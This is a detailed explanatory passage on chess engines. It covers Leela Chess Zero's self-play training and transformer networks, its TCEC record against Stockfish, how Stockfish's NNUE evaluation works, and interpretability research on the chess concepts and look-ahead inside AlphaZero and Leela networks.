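Outsiders could check DeepMind's results only by rebuilding the engine. In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero (Lc0, or Leela), an attempt to do so publicly. The obstacle was computing power, since AlphaZero had used 5,000 TPUs to play its training games. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) describes how Leela spread this work over volunteers' computers. Each volunteer's machine downloads the latest network, plays games against itself and sends them to a central server, which trains the next network on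 them. By June 2025 volunteers had contributed more than 2.5 billion games, nearly 60 times as many as AlphaZero played, although these belong to many separate training runs.

Leela's first networks used the same type of design as AlphaZero's, but in 2022 the project began replacing it with a transformer. In each layer of a transformer, every square can collect information from all 64 squares at once, and the weight given to each depends on the position. Information about a piece on a8 can therefore reach a rook on a1 after one layer, instead of the seven needed in the earlier design. The BT4 network, which played for Leela in TCEC from 2024, has 15 such layers and describes every square with 1,024 numbers, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

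Ordinary transformers have no built-in information about which squares are related. Those behind language models usually treat nearby items as related, which suits words in a sentence but not chess, where a bishop can move across the board. Monroe and Philip Chalmers, who designed Leela's transformers, added a component that uses the whole position to adjust the attention between every pair of squares. With a white rook on c1, for example, it steers attention to squares a rook's move away, and other parts of the network pick out the black knight on c5. In the late game, one of its patterns shifts from many kinds of piece movement to king moves. Monroe and colleagues found that this component made small test networks 83 Elo points stronger than a simpler way of encoding the squares did.

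Another comparison tested full-sized networks inside the complete engine, in 2,000 games at three different speeds. Leela with a transformer of 191 million weights was consistently more than 100 Elo points stronger than Leela with an older-style network of 195 million. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points between versions 16 and 17, after 14 months of development. Without any search, the transformer solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles by playing its most probable move, against 82.1% for the older design, and needed about 40% less arithmetic.

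The training has moved away from AlphaZero's cycle as well. Playing the games takes by far the most computation, so developers now often reuse games from an earlier run. For the 191-million-weight network, Monroe and colleagues took self-play games from an April 2024 run, in which a smaller transformer had searched 600 positions per move. They kept only games from after that engine had stopped improving. The new network learned to predict the earlier engine's search results and the outcomes of its games, but played none of the training games itself.

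These networks learn chess from games that other networks produced through self-play. The games contain no human moves, and no person has scored the positions. People do make more of the choices than they did with AlphaZero, including which games to keep and how to fit the network to the geometry of the board. That fitting added a great deal of strength. It makes it easier for the network to learn that a rook acts along files and ranks, but it does not specify when a rook is well placed. Monroe and colleagues also found that new networks reached virtually the same strength whether an older-style network or a transformer had produced their training games. This suggests that what a network learns depends mainly on how well its teacher network plays.

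### Results in the Top Chess Engine Championship

Unlike AlphaZero, Leela has played a series of matches run by a third party, TCEC. In each season the best engines compete in several divisions, and the top two in the highest, called Premier, play a 100-game superfinal for the title. The organiser, Chessdom, supplies the opening positions, and each engine plays every position with both colours. Many of the positions deliberately favour one side because, according to Chessdom, engines are now so strong that only risky openings produce enough decisive games. Leela runs on graphics cards and Stockfish on ordinary processors. In Season 17, Leela had four high-end cards and Stockfish had 88 cores.

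Leela's first appearance, in April 2018, was a disaster. It finished last in the lowest division with one win and two draws in 28 games, and it won that game only because its opponent crashed. Less than a year later it lost the superfinal to Stockfish by a single point. The two have since met in twelve more:

| Season | Ended | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score | Leela's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
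| 14 | Feb 2019 | 9, 81, 10 | 49.5 | −3 |
| 15 | May 2019 | 14, 79, 7 | 53.5 | +24 |
| 17 | Apr 2020 | 17, 71, 12 | 52.5 | +17 |
| 18 | Jul 2020 | 16, 61, 23 | 46.5 | −24 |
| 19 | Oct 2020 | 9, 73, 18 | 45.5 | −31 |
| 20 | Feb 2021 | 8, 78, 14 | 47 | −21 |
| 21 | Aug 2021 | 7, 74, 19 | 44 | −42 |
| 23 | Nov 2022 | 10, 63, 27 | 41.5 | −60 |
| 24 | Apr 2023 | 16, 64, 20 | 48 | −14 |
| 25 | Oct 2023 | 23, 50, 27 | 48 | −14 |
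| 26 | Jun 2024 | 17, 52, 31 | 43 | −49 |
| 27 | Jan 2025 | 18, 47, 35 | 41.5 | −60 |
| 28 | Sep 2025 | 21, 43, 36 | 42.5 | −53 |

Leela won the TCEC title twice, in 2019 and 2020, against a Stockfish that still had a handcrafted evaluation. Neither win is large enough to prove that Leela was the stronger engine, because with only 21 decisive games in the first match and 29 in the second, luck could have moved either score by three or four points. But Leela also beat Stockfish 106–94 in another 2020 tournament, which Chess.com reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*, and the three wins together show that it had at least caught up. Stockfish took back the TCEC title in Season 18, by a margin that *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* calls convincing. From Season 19, a small neural network replaced most of Stockfish's handcrafted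 evaluation, and Leela has not won a superfinal since. In the nine superfinals it played from that season on, Leela scored 401 points out of 900, about 38 Elo points behind Stockfish.

Leela has done better in some of TCEC's other events. In January 2023 it won the knockout Cup, beating Stockfish 8.5–7.5 in the final. In 2024 it won two Swiss tournaments, in which about 40 engines play opponents with similar scores. The organisers report in Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* that Leela finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17, which drew its match with Leela but dropped points to weaker engines. Unlike a superfinal, a Swiss tournament therefore measures how reliably an engine beats the rest of the field.

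In Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026, Leela missed the superfinal for the first time since 2022. In the Premier Division, Stockfish scored 35 points from 56 games, the newcomer Reckless 34 and Leela 31 (Chessdom, *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*). Stockfish then beat Reckless, another alpha-beta engine, 59–41 for its twelfth title in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela is still close to the top, though. In November 2026 it reached the final of the Cup and lost to Stockfish by only 12.5–11.5.

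The hardware argument has reversed since 2017. In January 2026 the TalkChess user Jouni Uski complained, in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, that Leela needed eight top-end graphics cards costing some €20,000 to match the strength Stockfish would have on a €500 processor. If this one user's estimate is even roughly right, Leela's close second place depends on hardware that few chess players own.

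### What the matches prove about learning without heuristics

Before 2017, chess programmers had good reasons to doubt that an engine like AlphaZero could work. Engines with Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than those with alpha-beta search, and neural networks had been too slow to compete with handcrafted formulas. The 2018 match showed that an engine with no human chess heuristics, such as the rule that doubled pawns are weak, could beat one of the best engines that relied on them. Leela's titles, won under conditions that neither DeepMind nor Leela's developers controlled, confirmed that such an engine can play at the highest level.

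The results since 2020 rule out the stronger claim that human heuristics hold an engine back. Stockfish replaced its human-written evaluation with a learned one but kept its human-designed search, and it has won every TCEC superfinal against Leela since. The search heuristics still seem to be worth keeping, at least on the hardware that TCEC provides.

A match also compares whole systems. AlphaZero beat Stockfish using a different evaluation, search and chips, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers can measure the effect of one part by changing it alone, as Monroe and colleagues did when they changed only Leela's network and gained 100 points.

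Strength does not imply new ideas, since an engine could win 155 games in 1,000 and lose 6 by applying familiar principles a little more accurately.

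## Learned evaluation inside a human-designed search

The small neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 came from computer shogi. The strongest shogi programs had been using machine learning in their evaluations for about a decade, but they still scored a position by adding up weights, one for each arrangement of a king and two other pieces. Nasu (2018) argued in *EUNN* that such a sum cannot express a relationship between pieces that helps in one situation and is useless in another. Neural networks can express such relationships, but most of those that shogi programmers had tried were so large that they needed graphics chips. Only AlphaZero, which ran on Google's own chips, had reached the top level with a neural network.

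Nasu designed a network for ordinary processors and called it NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. Nasu chose its size so that a program could search as many positions per second as it had with the sum. NNUE also evaluates one position at a time, which suits alpha-beta search because the search uses each new score to decide what to skip. Graphics chips work efficiently only on large batches of positions.

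The programmer Hisayori Noda built NNUE into Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's article *Stockfish NNUE*. Stockfish's developers adopted it on 6 August 2020. In 60,000 fast test games against the same engine with its handcrafted evaluation, the NNUE version scored 63%, a lead of 93 Elo points, according to Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation*. In 40,000 slightly slower games with eight threads, the lead was 89 points. Both sides used the same hardware and essentially the same search, so the tests measured the effect of the evaluation much more directly than AlphaZero's matches had. The NNUE version was stronger even though the network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search.

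### What one move changes

The input to the 2020 network was two lists of yes-or-no features, one for each king. Each feature combines the square of the list's king with the type, colour and square of one non-king piece, such as "white king on e1, white knight on g1". A feature has the value 1 if it is true of the position and 0 otherwise. Each list has 64 king squares × 10 kinds of piece × 64 piece squares = 40,960 combinations, plus 64 inputs left over from a shogi rule, for a total of 41,024. At the start of a game, 30 features in each list have the value 1, one for each piece other than the kings.

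Every feature has 256 weights in the first layer. This layer calculates 256 sums for each king by adding the weights of the features that are on to 256 constants.

Suppose White opens with 1.Nf3, moving a knight from g1 to f3. In the white king's list, "white king on e1, white knight on g1" goes off and "white king on e1, white knight on f3" comes on. The same happens in the black king's list, with the black king on e8. The other 29 features in each list stay as they were, so the program can correct the old sums:

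new sums = old sums − weights of the features now off + weights of the features now on

For example, imagine a tiny layer with only two sums, 5 and 2. If the weights for the knight on g1 are 1 and 3, and those for the knight on f3 are 2 and −1, the new sums are 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 and 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. With the real layer sizes, evaluating the position after 1.Nf3 takes this much arithmetic:

| | Multiplying every input by its weights | Adding only the features that are on | Updating the old sums |
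|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 21,004,288 multiplications | 15,360 additions | 1,024 additions |
| Later layers | 17,440 multiplications | 17,440 multiplications | 17,440 multiplications |

Updating takes a fifteenth as many additions as a fresh sum. A capture takes more, 1,536 additions, because two features go off and one comes on in each list. A king move takes 7,680, because every feature in that king's list includes the king's square, so all 30 change and the program has to add up that half again. The other king's list stays the same. The saving also shrinks as pieces leave the board, because a fresh sum then has fewer features to add.

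The later layers have no such shortcut, so Nasu kept them small. The program replaces every negative sum with 0 and every sum above 1 with 1. It then puts the 256 results for the player to move in front of the 256 for the opponent. Three more steps turn these 512 numbers into 32, then another 32, and finally one score.

The cut-off at 0 and 1 lets the same feature matter in one position and not in another, which a plain sum cannot do. Suppose a knight on f3 adds 0.3 to one of the sums. If the other pieces bring that sum to 0.2, the knight raises it to 0.5. If they bring it to −0.6, the knight raises it to −0.3, but the program turns both numbers into 0, so the knight has no effect there.

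The whole evaluation takes fewer than 20,000 steps. One of Leela's tournament networks needs 12.5 billion operations for each position, several hundred thousand times as much work.

### Learning from Stockfish, then from Leela

NNUE is trained on positions that an engine has already scored, rather than through AlphaZero's self-play cycle. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output comes close to those scores. For the first chess networks, the scores came from moderate-depth searches of millions of positions. These networks therefore learned to estimate a search's score without searching, much as AlphaZero's policy learns from its search.

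The difference is that the scores came from Stockfish. Its only evaluation when this work began was handcrafted, so the earliest networks probably learned human piece values and king safety rules indirectly.

For Stockfish 14, Stockfish's developers then combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. By Stockfish 17, they were calling Leela's open data "essential for training our NNUE networks". The gains below come from Stockfish's announcements, except the Stockfish 12 figure, which is from Chess.com's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (2020).

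| Version | Change to the evaluation or its training | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 | First release with NNUE | About 130 over Stockfish 11 |
| Stockfish 13 | Training on billions of positions | At least 35 over Stockfish 12 |
| Stockfish 14 | Leela's evaluations added; a larger network | At least 400 over Stockfish 7, from 2016 |
| Stockfish 16 | More weights; Leela's data still in use | Up to 50 over Stockfish 15 |
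| Stockfish 16.1 | Handcrafted evaluation removed | Up to 27 over Stockfish 16 |
| Stockfish 18 | Over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations; new inputs for threatened pieces | Up to 46 over Stockfish 17 |
| Stockfish 19 | Hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network; new inputs for pairs of pawns | Up to 44 over Stockfish 18 |

These gains include improvements to the search and the speed of the code, and most were measured in games between two versions of Stockfish. An engine usually gains less against unrelated opponents than against its own predecessor, so adding up the column would overstate the progress.

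The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. Its developers write that Stockfish consistently wins engine championships, and the results of the TCEC superfinals support this claim.

### The end of the handcrafted evaluation

Stockfish's developers kept the old formula at first. In August 2020 they made the engine a hybrid, which used the network when material was roughly balanced and the formula when one side was far ahead. The formula was faster, and fine judgement is unnecessary when one side has an extra queen. The change made Stockfish up to 10% faster and added about 20 Elo points, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

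Stockfish's developers removed the classical evaluation formula in July 2023. By then it handled only nearly decided positions, yet it made up about a quarter of the engine's code. According to the message accompanying the change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they had kept the formula in case it could supply inputs to the network or help the search, but it did neither. In three tests of 100,000 games each, at different settings, removing it weakened the engine by only 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 points. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

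Speed in easy positions, the formula's last advantage, did not need human chess knowledge either. Stockfish 16.1 used a second, smaller network to evaluate those positions quickly. Stockfish 19 went back to a single network, and its developers report that this made the engine stronger in positions where the small one had done badly.

Other engines also adopted learned evaluation. Matovic (2024), in *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation?*, recalled that Xiphos was the last engine with a handcrafted evaluation in the top ten of CCRL, a well-known engine rating list.

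### The human rules that remain

Alpha-beta search skips moves that cannot change the result. Modern engines also skip moves that probably will not change it, using rules that people devised.

Late move reductions are the simplest example. The engine sorts the legal moves by how promising they look, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. If one of the later moves scores better than the best move so far, the engine searches it again to full depth. With 30 legal moves per turn and good move ordering, searching two half-moves less deeply takes about a thirtieth of the work, so the engine can use the time saved to search promising lines more deeply. But it may miss a quiet move whose benefit appears only at full depth.

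Null-move pruning relies on the fact that making a move in chess is nearly always better than passing. The engine skips its turn, and if its position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the engine stops searching there. This fails in the rare positions, mostly endgames, where every legal move makes things worse, so engines need further rules to limit the errors.

Stockfish 18 refined a method called correction history, in which the search adjusts the network's scores as it goes. If deeper searches keep scoring positions with a certain pawn structure lower than the network did, the engine lowers its estimates for other positions with that structure. The developers say this and other refinements made Stockfish much better at evaluating fortresses, defensive set-ups that the stronger side cannot break.

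These rules contain little advice about strategy. Late move reductions, for example, do not favour a pawn storm over a queenside attack. When a programmer proposes a change, Fishtest, the project's testing system, plays the new version against the old on volunteers' computers. The results, rather than the programmer's authority, determine whether the change stays. By Stockfish 16, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores.

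### An old computer with a new engine

Engines improved for decades before NNUE, partly because programmers wrote better software and partly because computers became faster. Carlini (2026) compared the two effects in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* by running old and new engines on a used PC with 64 megabytes of memory and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor that Intel released in November 1995. Language models wrote the code to adapt the engines.

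The baseline was Crafty, a competitive engine of the time whose source code is available. All the ratings below are for one second per move:

| Engine | Computer | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1,999 ± 90 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern PC | 2,614 ± 97 |
| Crafty with modern search methods and NNUE | Pentium Pro | 2,718 ± 34 |
| Stockfish, with only the changes needed to run | Pentium Pro | 2,496 ± 64 |
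| Stockfish, tuned for the old processor | Pentium Pro | 2,846 ± 35 |

Moving the 1996 program to a modern computer gained 615 points, while modernising the program on the old computer gained about 720. Carlini adds these up to 1,335 points and credits the larger part to better programming.

Carlini also played the tuned Stockfish on the Pentium Pro against the 1996 Crafty on the modern PC. Stockfish won 78 of 100 games, drew 17 and lost 5, a lead of about 320 Elo points, so thirty years of better software made more difference in this match than thirty years of faster hardware.

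The exact split is less certain than the result of the match. The two gains differ by about 105 points, which is roughly the margin of error, so an even split is also possible. Software and hardware are also hard to separate, because some of what counts as better programming is skill in using newer machines. Stockfish lost 350 points when Carlini ran it on the Pentium Pro without tuning, because its developers had written it for modern processors.

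The experiment also combines human-designed and learned improvements, since the modernised Crafty got NNUE along with late move reductions and correction history. Older engines give some idea of how much came from each. Carlini puts the best programs on ordinary 1996 computers at roughly 2,300 Elo. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, which had a handcrafted evaluation, would have played at about 3,000 on 1997 computing power. Carlini estimates that today's Stockfish would play at 3,300 on the Pentium Pro in games with normal thinking time. These figures come from different tests and may not share exactly the same scale, but they suggest that most of the software gain came before learned evaluation.

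A TalkChess post, *The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025), supports this. It describes games on 2020 hardware between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and the last version of Stockfish without NNUE. Stockfish won by a wide margin even though Fruit had a thousand times as much thinking time. Both engines had handcrafted evaluations, so fifteen years of human work on search and evaluation had outweighed Fruit's extra time.

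### Whether strength still needs human heuristics

Supporters of pure self-play can point to Stockfish, where learned evaluation has outperformed human chess knowledge at judging positions. Its developers had spent more than a decade tuning one of the best handcrafted evaluations in existence, but a small network beat it by about 90 points at half the search speed. Three years later, removing the handcrafted evaluation altogether weakened Stockfish by about 2 points. Since then, Stockfish has been trained largely on scores from Leela, whose networks learned from self-play games, and Stockfish 19 was trained entirely on Leela's scores.

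Learning has even reduced engines' need for some exact calculation. Engines can consult endgame tablebases, which store perfect play for positions with few pieces. According to *Useful data*, a copy of a page from Stockfish's wiki, tables for up to six pieces added about 15 Elo points to Stockfish 6 to 8 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. The gain fell clearly in the version that introduced NNUE.

Defenders of human design can answer that Stockfish, which combines Leela's evaluation of positions with a search that people have refined for decades, still beats Leela in the TCEC superfinals. Stockfish was also improving before it had any network. The announcement of Stockfish 11, which had none, put its gain over the version that lost to AlphaZero at 150 Elo points, nearly three times AlphaZero's lead of 52 in the 2018 match. AlphaZero had therefore not shown that handcrafted engines were near their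 limit. The gain does not prove that Stockfish 11 would have beaten AlphaZero, since gains against an engine's own older versions shrink against other opponents, and Leela beat Stockfish in the superfinal of April 2020.

Human choices have also returned to the network's input. The 2020 features already reflected a judgement that a piece's value depends on where the kings stand. Stockfish 18 added features that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added features for pairs of pawns. A large network could work out threats from where the pieces stand, but one that must run in a fraction of a microsecond has little time to do so. Supplying the threats directly therefore helps, though training still determines how much each one counts.

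The best argument for the human-designed search is that it needs less computing power. Leela needs 12.5 billion operations to evaluate a position, so a graphics card that carried out 100 trillion operations per second without waste could evaluate 8,000 positions per second. Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million per second on the fastest processors. Leela evaluates each position so much better that it can nearly make up the difference, but only with a lot of hardware, such as the €20,000 of graphics cards in the TalkChess user's estimate.

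With enough hardware, Leela can beat Stockfish. In *Leela the forgotten engine*, the chess programmer Schröder matched it against Stockfish 17.1 in 3,000 games. Leela won 614, drew 2,121 and lost 265, a score of 55.8% and a lead of 40 Elo points. An engine can therefore play at the highest level without late move reductions or null-move pruning, but these human rules make that level far cheaper to reach. Whether strength still requires human heuristics depends on how much money the engine's owner can spend.

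Leela's part in training Stockfish makes it harder to tell where chess ideas come from. Since version 14, Stockfish's evaluation has been trained partly on Leela's scores, so a preference that originated in self-play could reach players who prepare with Stockfish, most of whom think of it as the conventional engine.

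## Which human chess concepts appear inside a self-taught network

AlphaZero's training rewarded its network for predicting the move its search would choose and the result of the game, not for describing positions in terms people would recognise. If familiar ideas such as king safety appear inside the network anyway, they probably follow from the game itself and not just from human habits of thought.

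McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google Brain, and one was Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion. They trained AlphaZero from scratch several times, for a million steps each time, and saved copies of the network along the way. They then studied the network without its search. A longer 2021 preprint with the same title describes the method in more detail.

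### How a linear probe works

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 main stages, called layers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, with 256 for each square. The activations are unlabelled, and a linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover a human concept from them.

Here, a concept is any rule that assigns a number to a position. The "bishop pair" rule gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. McGrath and colleagues took many concepts from Stockfish 8, whose handcrafted evaluation has separate formulas for material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

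The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For example, a bishop-pair probe for a layer with only three activations might have the weights 2, 0 and −1 and the constant −0.5. If the activations in some position are 1, 4 and 0.5, the total is 2 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. A standard function turns this into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, so the probe predicts a bishop pair. If the activations are 0.2, 3 and 0.6, the total is −0.7 and the probability is 0.33, so it predicts no bishop pair.

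The researchers fitted each probe to between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games, leaving the network unchanged. A penalty pushed most of the probe's weights to zero, so it had to rely on a small part of the layer. They then tested it on positions it had not seen. For yes-or-no concepts, they scored guessing as 0 and perfect answers as 1, so a probe that was right 90% of the time scored 0.8. For the other concepts they used r², where a score of 0.75 means that the probe's squared errors are a quarter as large as those from always guessing the average.

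A probe might succeed only because the concept is easy to read from the raw description of the position that the network takes as input. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to that input and to the untrained network. They did this for every concept, at every layer and at many points in training, which showed when and where in the network a concept became readable.

### Where and when the concepts appeared

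Many human concepts could be read off the trained network, though rarely perfectly:

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after layer 10, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| Can a player capture the opponent's queen? | High accuracy, rising over the early layers |
| Could the opponent give mate in one? | High accuracy, still rising in the late layers |
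| Stockfish 8's threats score | Clearest in an early layer, much weaker in later ones |
| Number of pawns on squares of a bishop's colour | Weak in every layer |

Most concepts were hard to read from the network until about step 32,000, 3% of the way through training. After that, the accuracy of reading them rose quickly. The bishop pair took longer. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that it was clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

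In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. The rise is partly due to the network's design, since information needs several layers to cross the board before the network can represent, for example, a bishop's attack on a distant queen. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers either choose a move or compute something not on their list of concepts.

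### Piece values and the turn away from Stockfish 8

A concept that can be read from the network does not necessarily affect its judgement. To find out which concepts did, the researchers tried to reproduce the network's value output, its estimate of the result, from human concepts alone. They began with the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The formula takes a weighted sum of these differences and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1.

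After about 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the traditional piece values used in Shannon's formula. Since nobody had given AlphaZero piece values, this is good evidence that the traditional values reflect how often extra pieces win games.

The researchers next fitted the value output to six of Stockfish 8's broader concepts. Material and space (control of territory) had a measurable effect by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility had no measurable effect until after step 8,000, and their weight grew substantially from step 32,000. According to Doggers's Chess.com report, *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, material later lost some of its importance as mobility and king safety gained.

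Unexpectedly, after about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish 8's material score became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers. That score adjusts the value of the pieces to the position. A simple piece count stayed readable, so the network still represented material. It may have used Stockfish-like information in early layers and then discarded it, stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or come to value material differently.

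The preprint favours a difference in valuation as the explanation, because an earlier study of AlphaZero's games had also found that it treated unequal material differently from Stockfish 8. This does not show that AlphaZero values material differently from grandmasters, who had long given up material when the position justified it. Showing that would require comparing AlphaZero's activations with human judgements.

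### Two histories of opening play

The researchers had saved networks from throughout training, so they could compare AlphaZero's changing choice of first move with five centuries of recorded human games. They measured the spread of choices by entropy, in bits. An entropy of *H* bits equals the spread of a choice among 2^*H* equally likely moves.

| | Entropy of White's first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
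|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps (average of three runs) | 2.86 bits | About 7 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | About 1.3 |
| Top human games, late twentieth century | 1.87 bits | About 3.7 |

AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves and narrowed them down, while people began almost exclusively with 1.e4 and slowly added alternatives. AlphaZero changed suddenly, with the probability of its four main replies to 1.e4 rising from 20% to 80% between training steps 25,000 and 60,000. After 1.e4 e5, it tried 2.d4 but almost immediately dropped it for 2.Nf3, the standard human choice.

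McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The human record consists mostly of games by good players, with only 135 games from the first four centuries, while AlphaZero's record includes the games it played as a beginner. Randomness in self-play also gives every first move some probability, so the figure of seven is weak evidence of which moves AlphaZero rates as good.

More revealing is what happened when the researchers trained AlphaZero again from different random weights. In the Ruy Lopez opening (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5), Black's two main replies are 3...a6 and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence. For a long time players thought the Berlin slightly worse. Kramnik used it successfully in his world championship match against Kasparov in 2000, and today many players consider the two moves equally good. These are the probabilities that four fully trained networks gave to Black's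 replies:

| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Each of the four networks strongly preferred one move, but only two preferred the Berlin. The probes, by contrast, gave much the same results on a second training run. Basic concepts therefore seem to follow reliably from chess, while a strong preference for an opening move can be an accident of training. Before concluding that an engine has revalued an opening, it is worth checking that a second engine agrees.

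### Kramnik's view of the learner's progress

Kramnik judged AlphaZero's development from its games, before he saw any of the other results. The researchers gave him 100 games from each of three matches between versions at different stages of training:

| Match | Result | What Kramnik saw |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 against 32,000 steps | The later version won all 100 games | The earlier version misjudged material in complicated positions |
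| 32,000 against 64,000 steps | The later version won 79 and lost 1 | The later version understood king safety better and made long-term sacrifices |
| 64,000 against 128,000 steps | The later version won 52 and lost 8 | The later version could tell which attacks would fail, accepted the sacrifices and defended |

His account matches the fitted weights, in which material came first and king safety later. It is useful evidence because he reached it by a different method.

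Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics (short sequences that win material or give mate) before it learned positional play. To test this, he picked ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the researchers had the versions play 1,000 games from each set. The 64,000-step version led the 32,000-step version by 365 Elo points in sharp openings and 343 in quiet ones. The 128,000-step version led the 64,000-step version by 152 and 123. The test supports his impression only weakly, because the differences between sharp and quiet openings are small and quiet openings lead to more draws, which shrink any rating difference.

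### What a probe cannot prove

The preprint acknowledges that a successful probe shows that some activations vary with a concept, but the network may be computing something else that usually accompanies it. This could easily happen with Stockfish 8's total score. AlphaZero's network and Stockfish's formula both estimate who is winning, so a probe could do well by reading the network's own estimate, even if the network calculated it differently.

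There is also no particular r² at which a concept counts as present. A poor score could mean that the network lacks the concept, that it values the concept's parts differently from Stockfish, or that it spreads the information over more activations than a sparse probe can use. The researchers suspect that this last problem explains why pawn concepts scored so badly, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

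Showing that the network uses a concept would require changing that concept and observing the effect on the output. This is difficult because changing one chess concept often changes others. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from a rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, which changes many other concepts.

### Looking ahead inside the network

Some concepts on the list, such as a threat of mate in one, involve calculating what could happen next. McGrath and colleagues found another sign of calculation in the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish 8's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula could ignore such captures because its search plays them out before scoring a position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its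 network has to take the next capture into account.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues later reported much longer calculation in a Leela network. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each square. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it has foreseen the mate, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, although no piece goes there until White's next turn.

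To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the solution no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions, copied the activations for a single square from the altered version into the original, and let the calculation continue. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the player's second move would land cut the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most sensitive unrelated square would have cut it only to about 37%.

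They also found the route the information takes. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information each square collects from every other. One of these, in layer 12, links the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this weight to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe identified the landing square of the player's second move in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

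These experiments changed the network's activations and observed the effect, so they are stronger evidence than a probe alone. But they used puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, so they show that the network can look ahead without measuring how often it does. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

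*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how far ahead the same network looks and how many lines it considers. Cruz found clear signs of the player's third move and weak signs of the fourth, seven half-moves into the line. In puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the squares of one often made the network choose the other. The effects varied widely with the type of position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* likewise finds that Leela's BT4 network works on its candidate moves largely in parallel.

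The network does not always play a move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network of Jenner and colleagues would play if its calculation stopped after each layer. The network's rating rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 after the last. But in 8,648 puzzles, it would have played the right move if stopped at an intermediate layer, and played a wrong one after the last. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

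In 97% of the puzzles the network missed, its value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers gave more weight to safe play, and when they reduced this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the missed puzzles. In these positions the network had calculated correctly, but a general preference for safety overrode the result.

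### How strong the network is without search

A network that picks its move without any search relies on what training has stored in its weights, so its playing strength is a rough measure of how much chess knowledge it holds. Monroe and colleagues compared several networks playing in two ways. In the first, the network plays the move to which it gives the highest probability, which takes one evaluation. In the second, it evaluates the position after every legal move and chooses the best, which takes about 20 evaluations and amounts to a search one move deep.

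| Network | Most probable move | Best position after one move |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's transformer, 191 million weights | 2,374 | 2,466 |
| Leela's older type of network, 195 million weights | 2,096 | 2,168 |
| DeepMind's network, 270 million weights | – | 2,299 |

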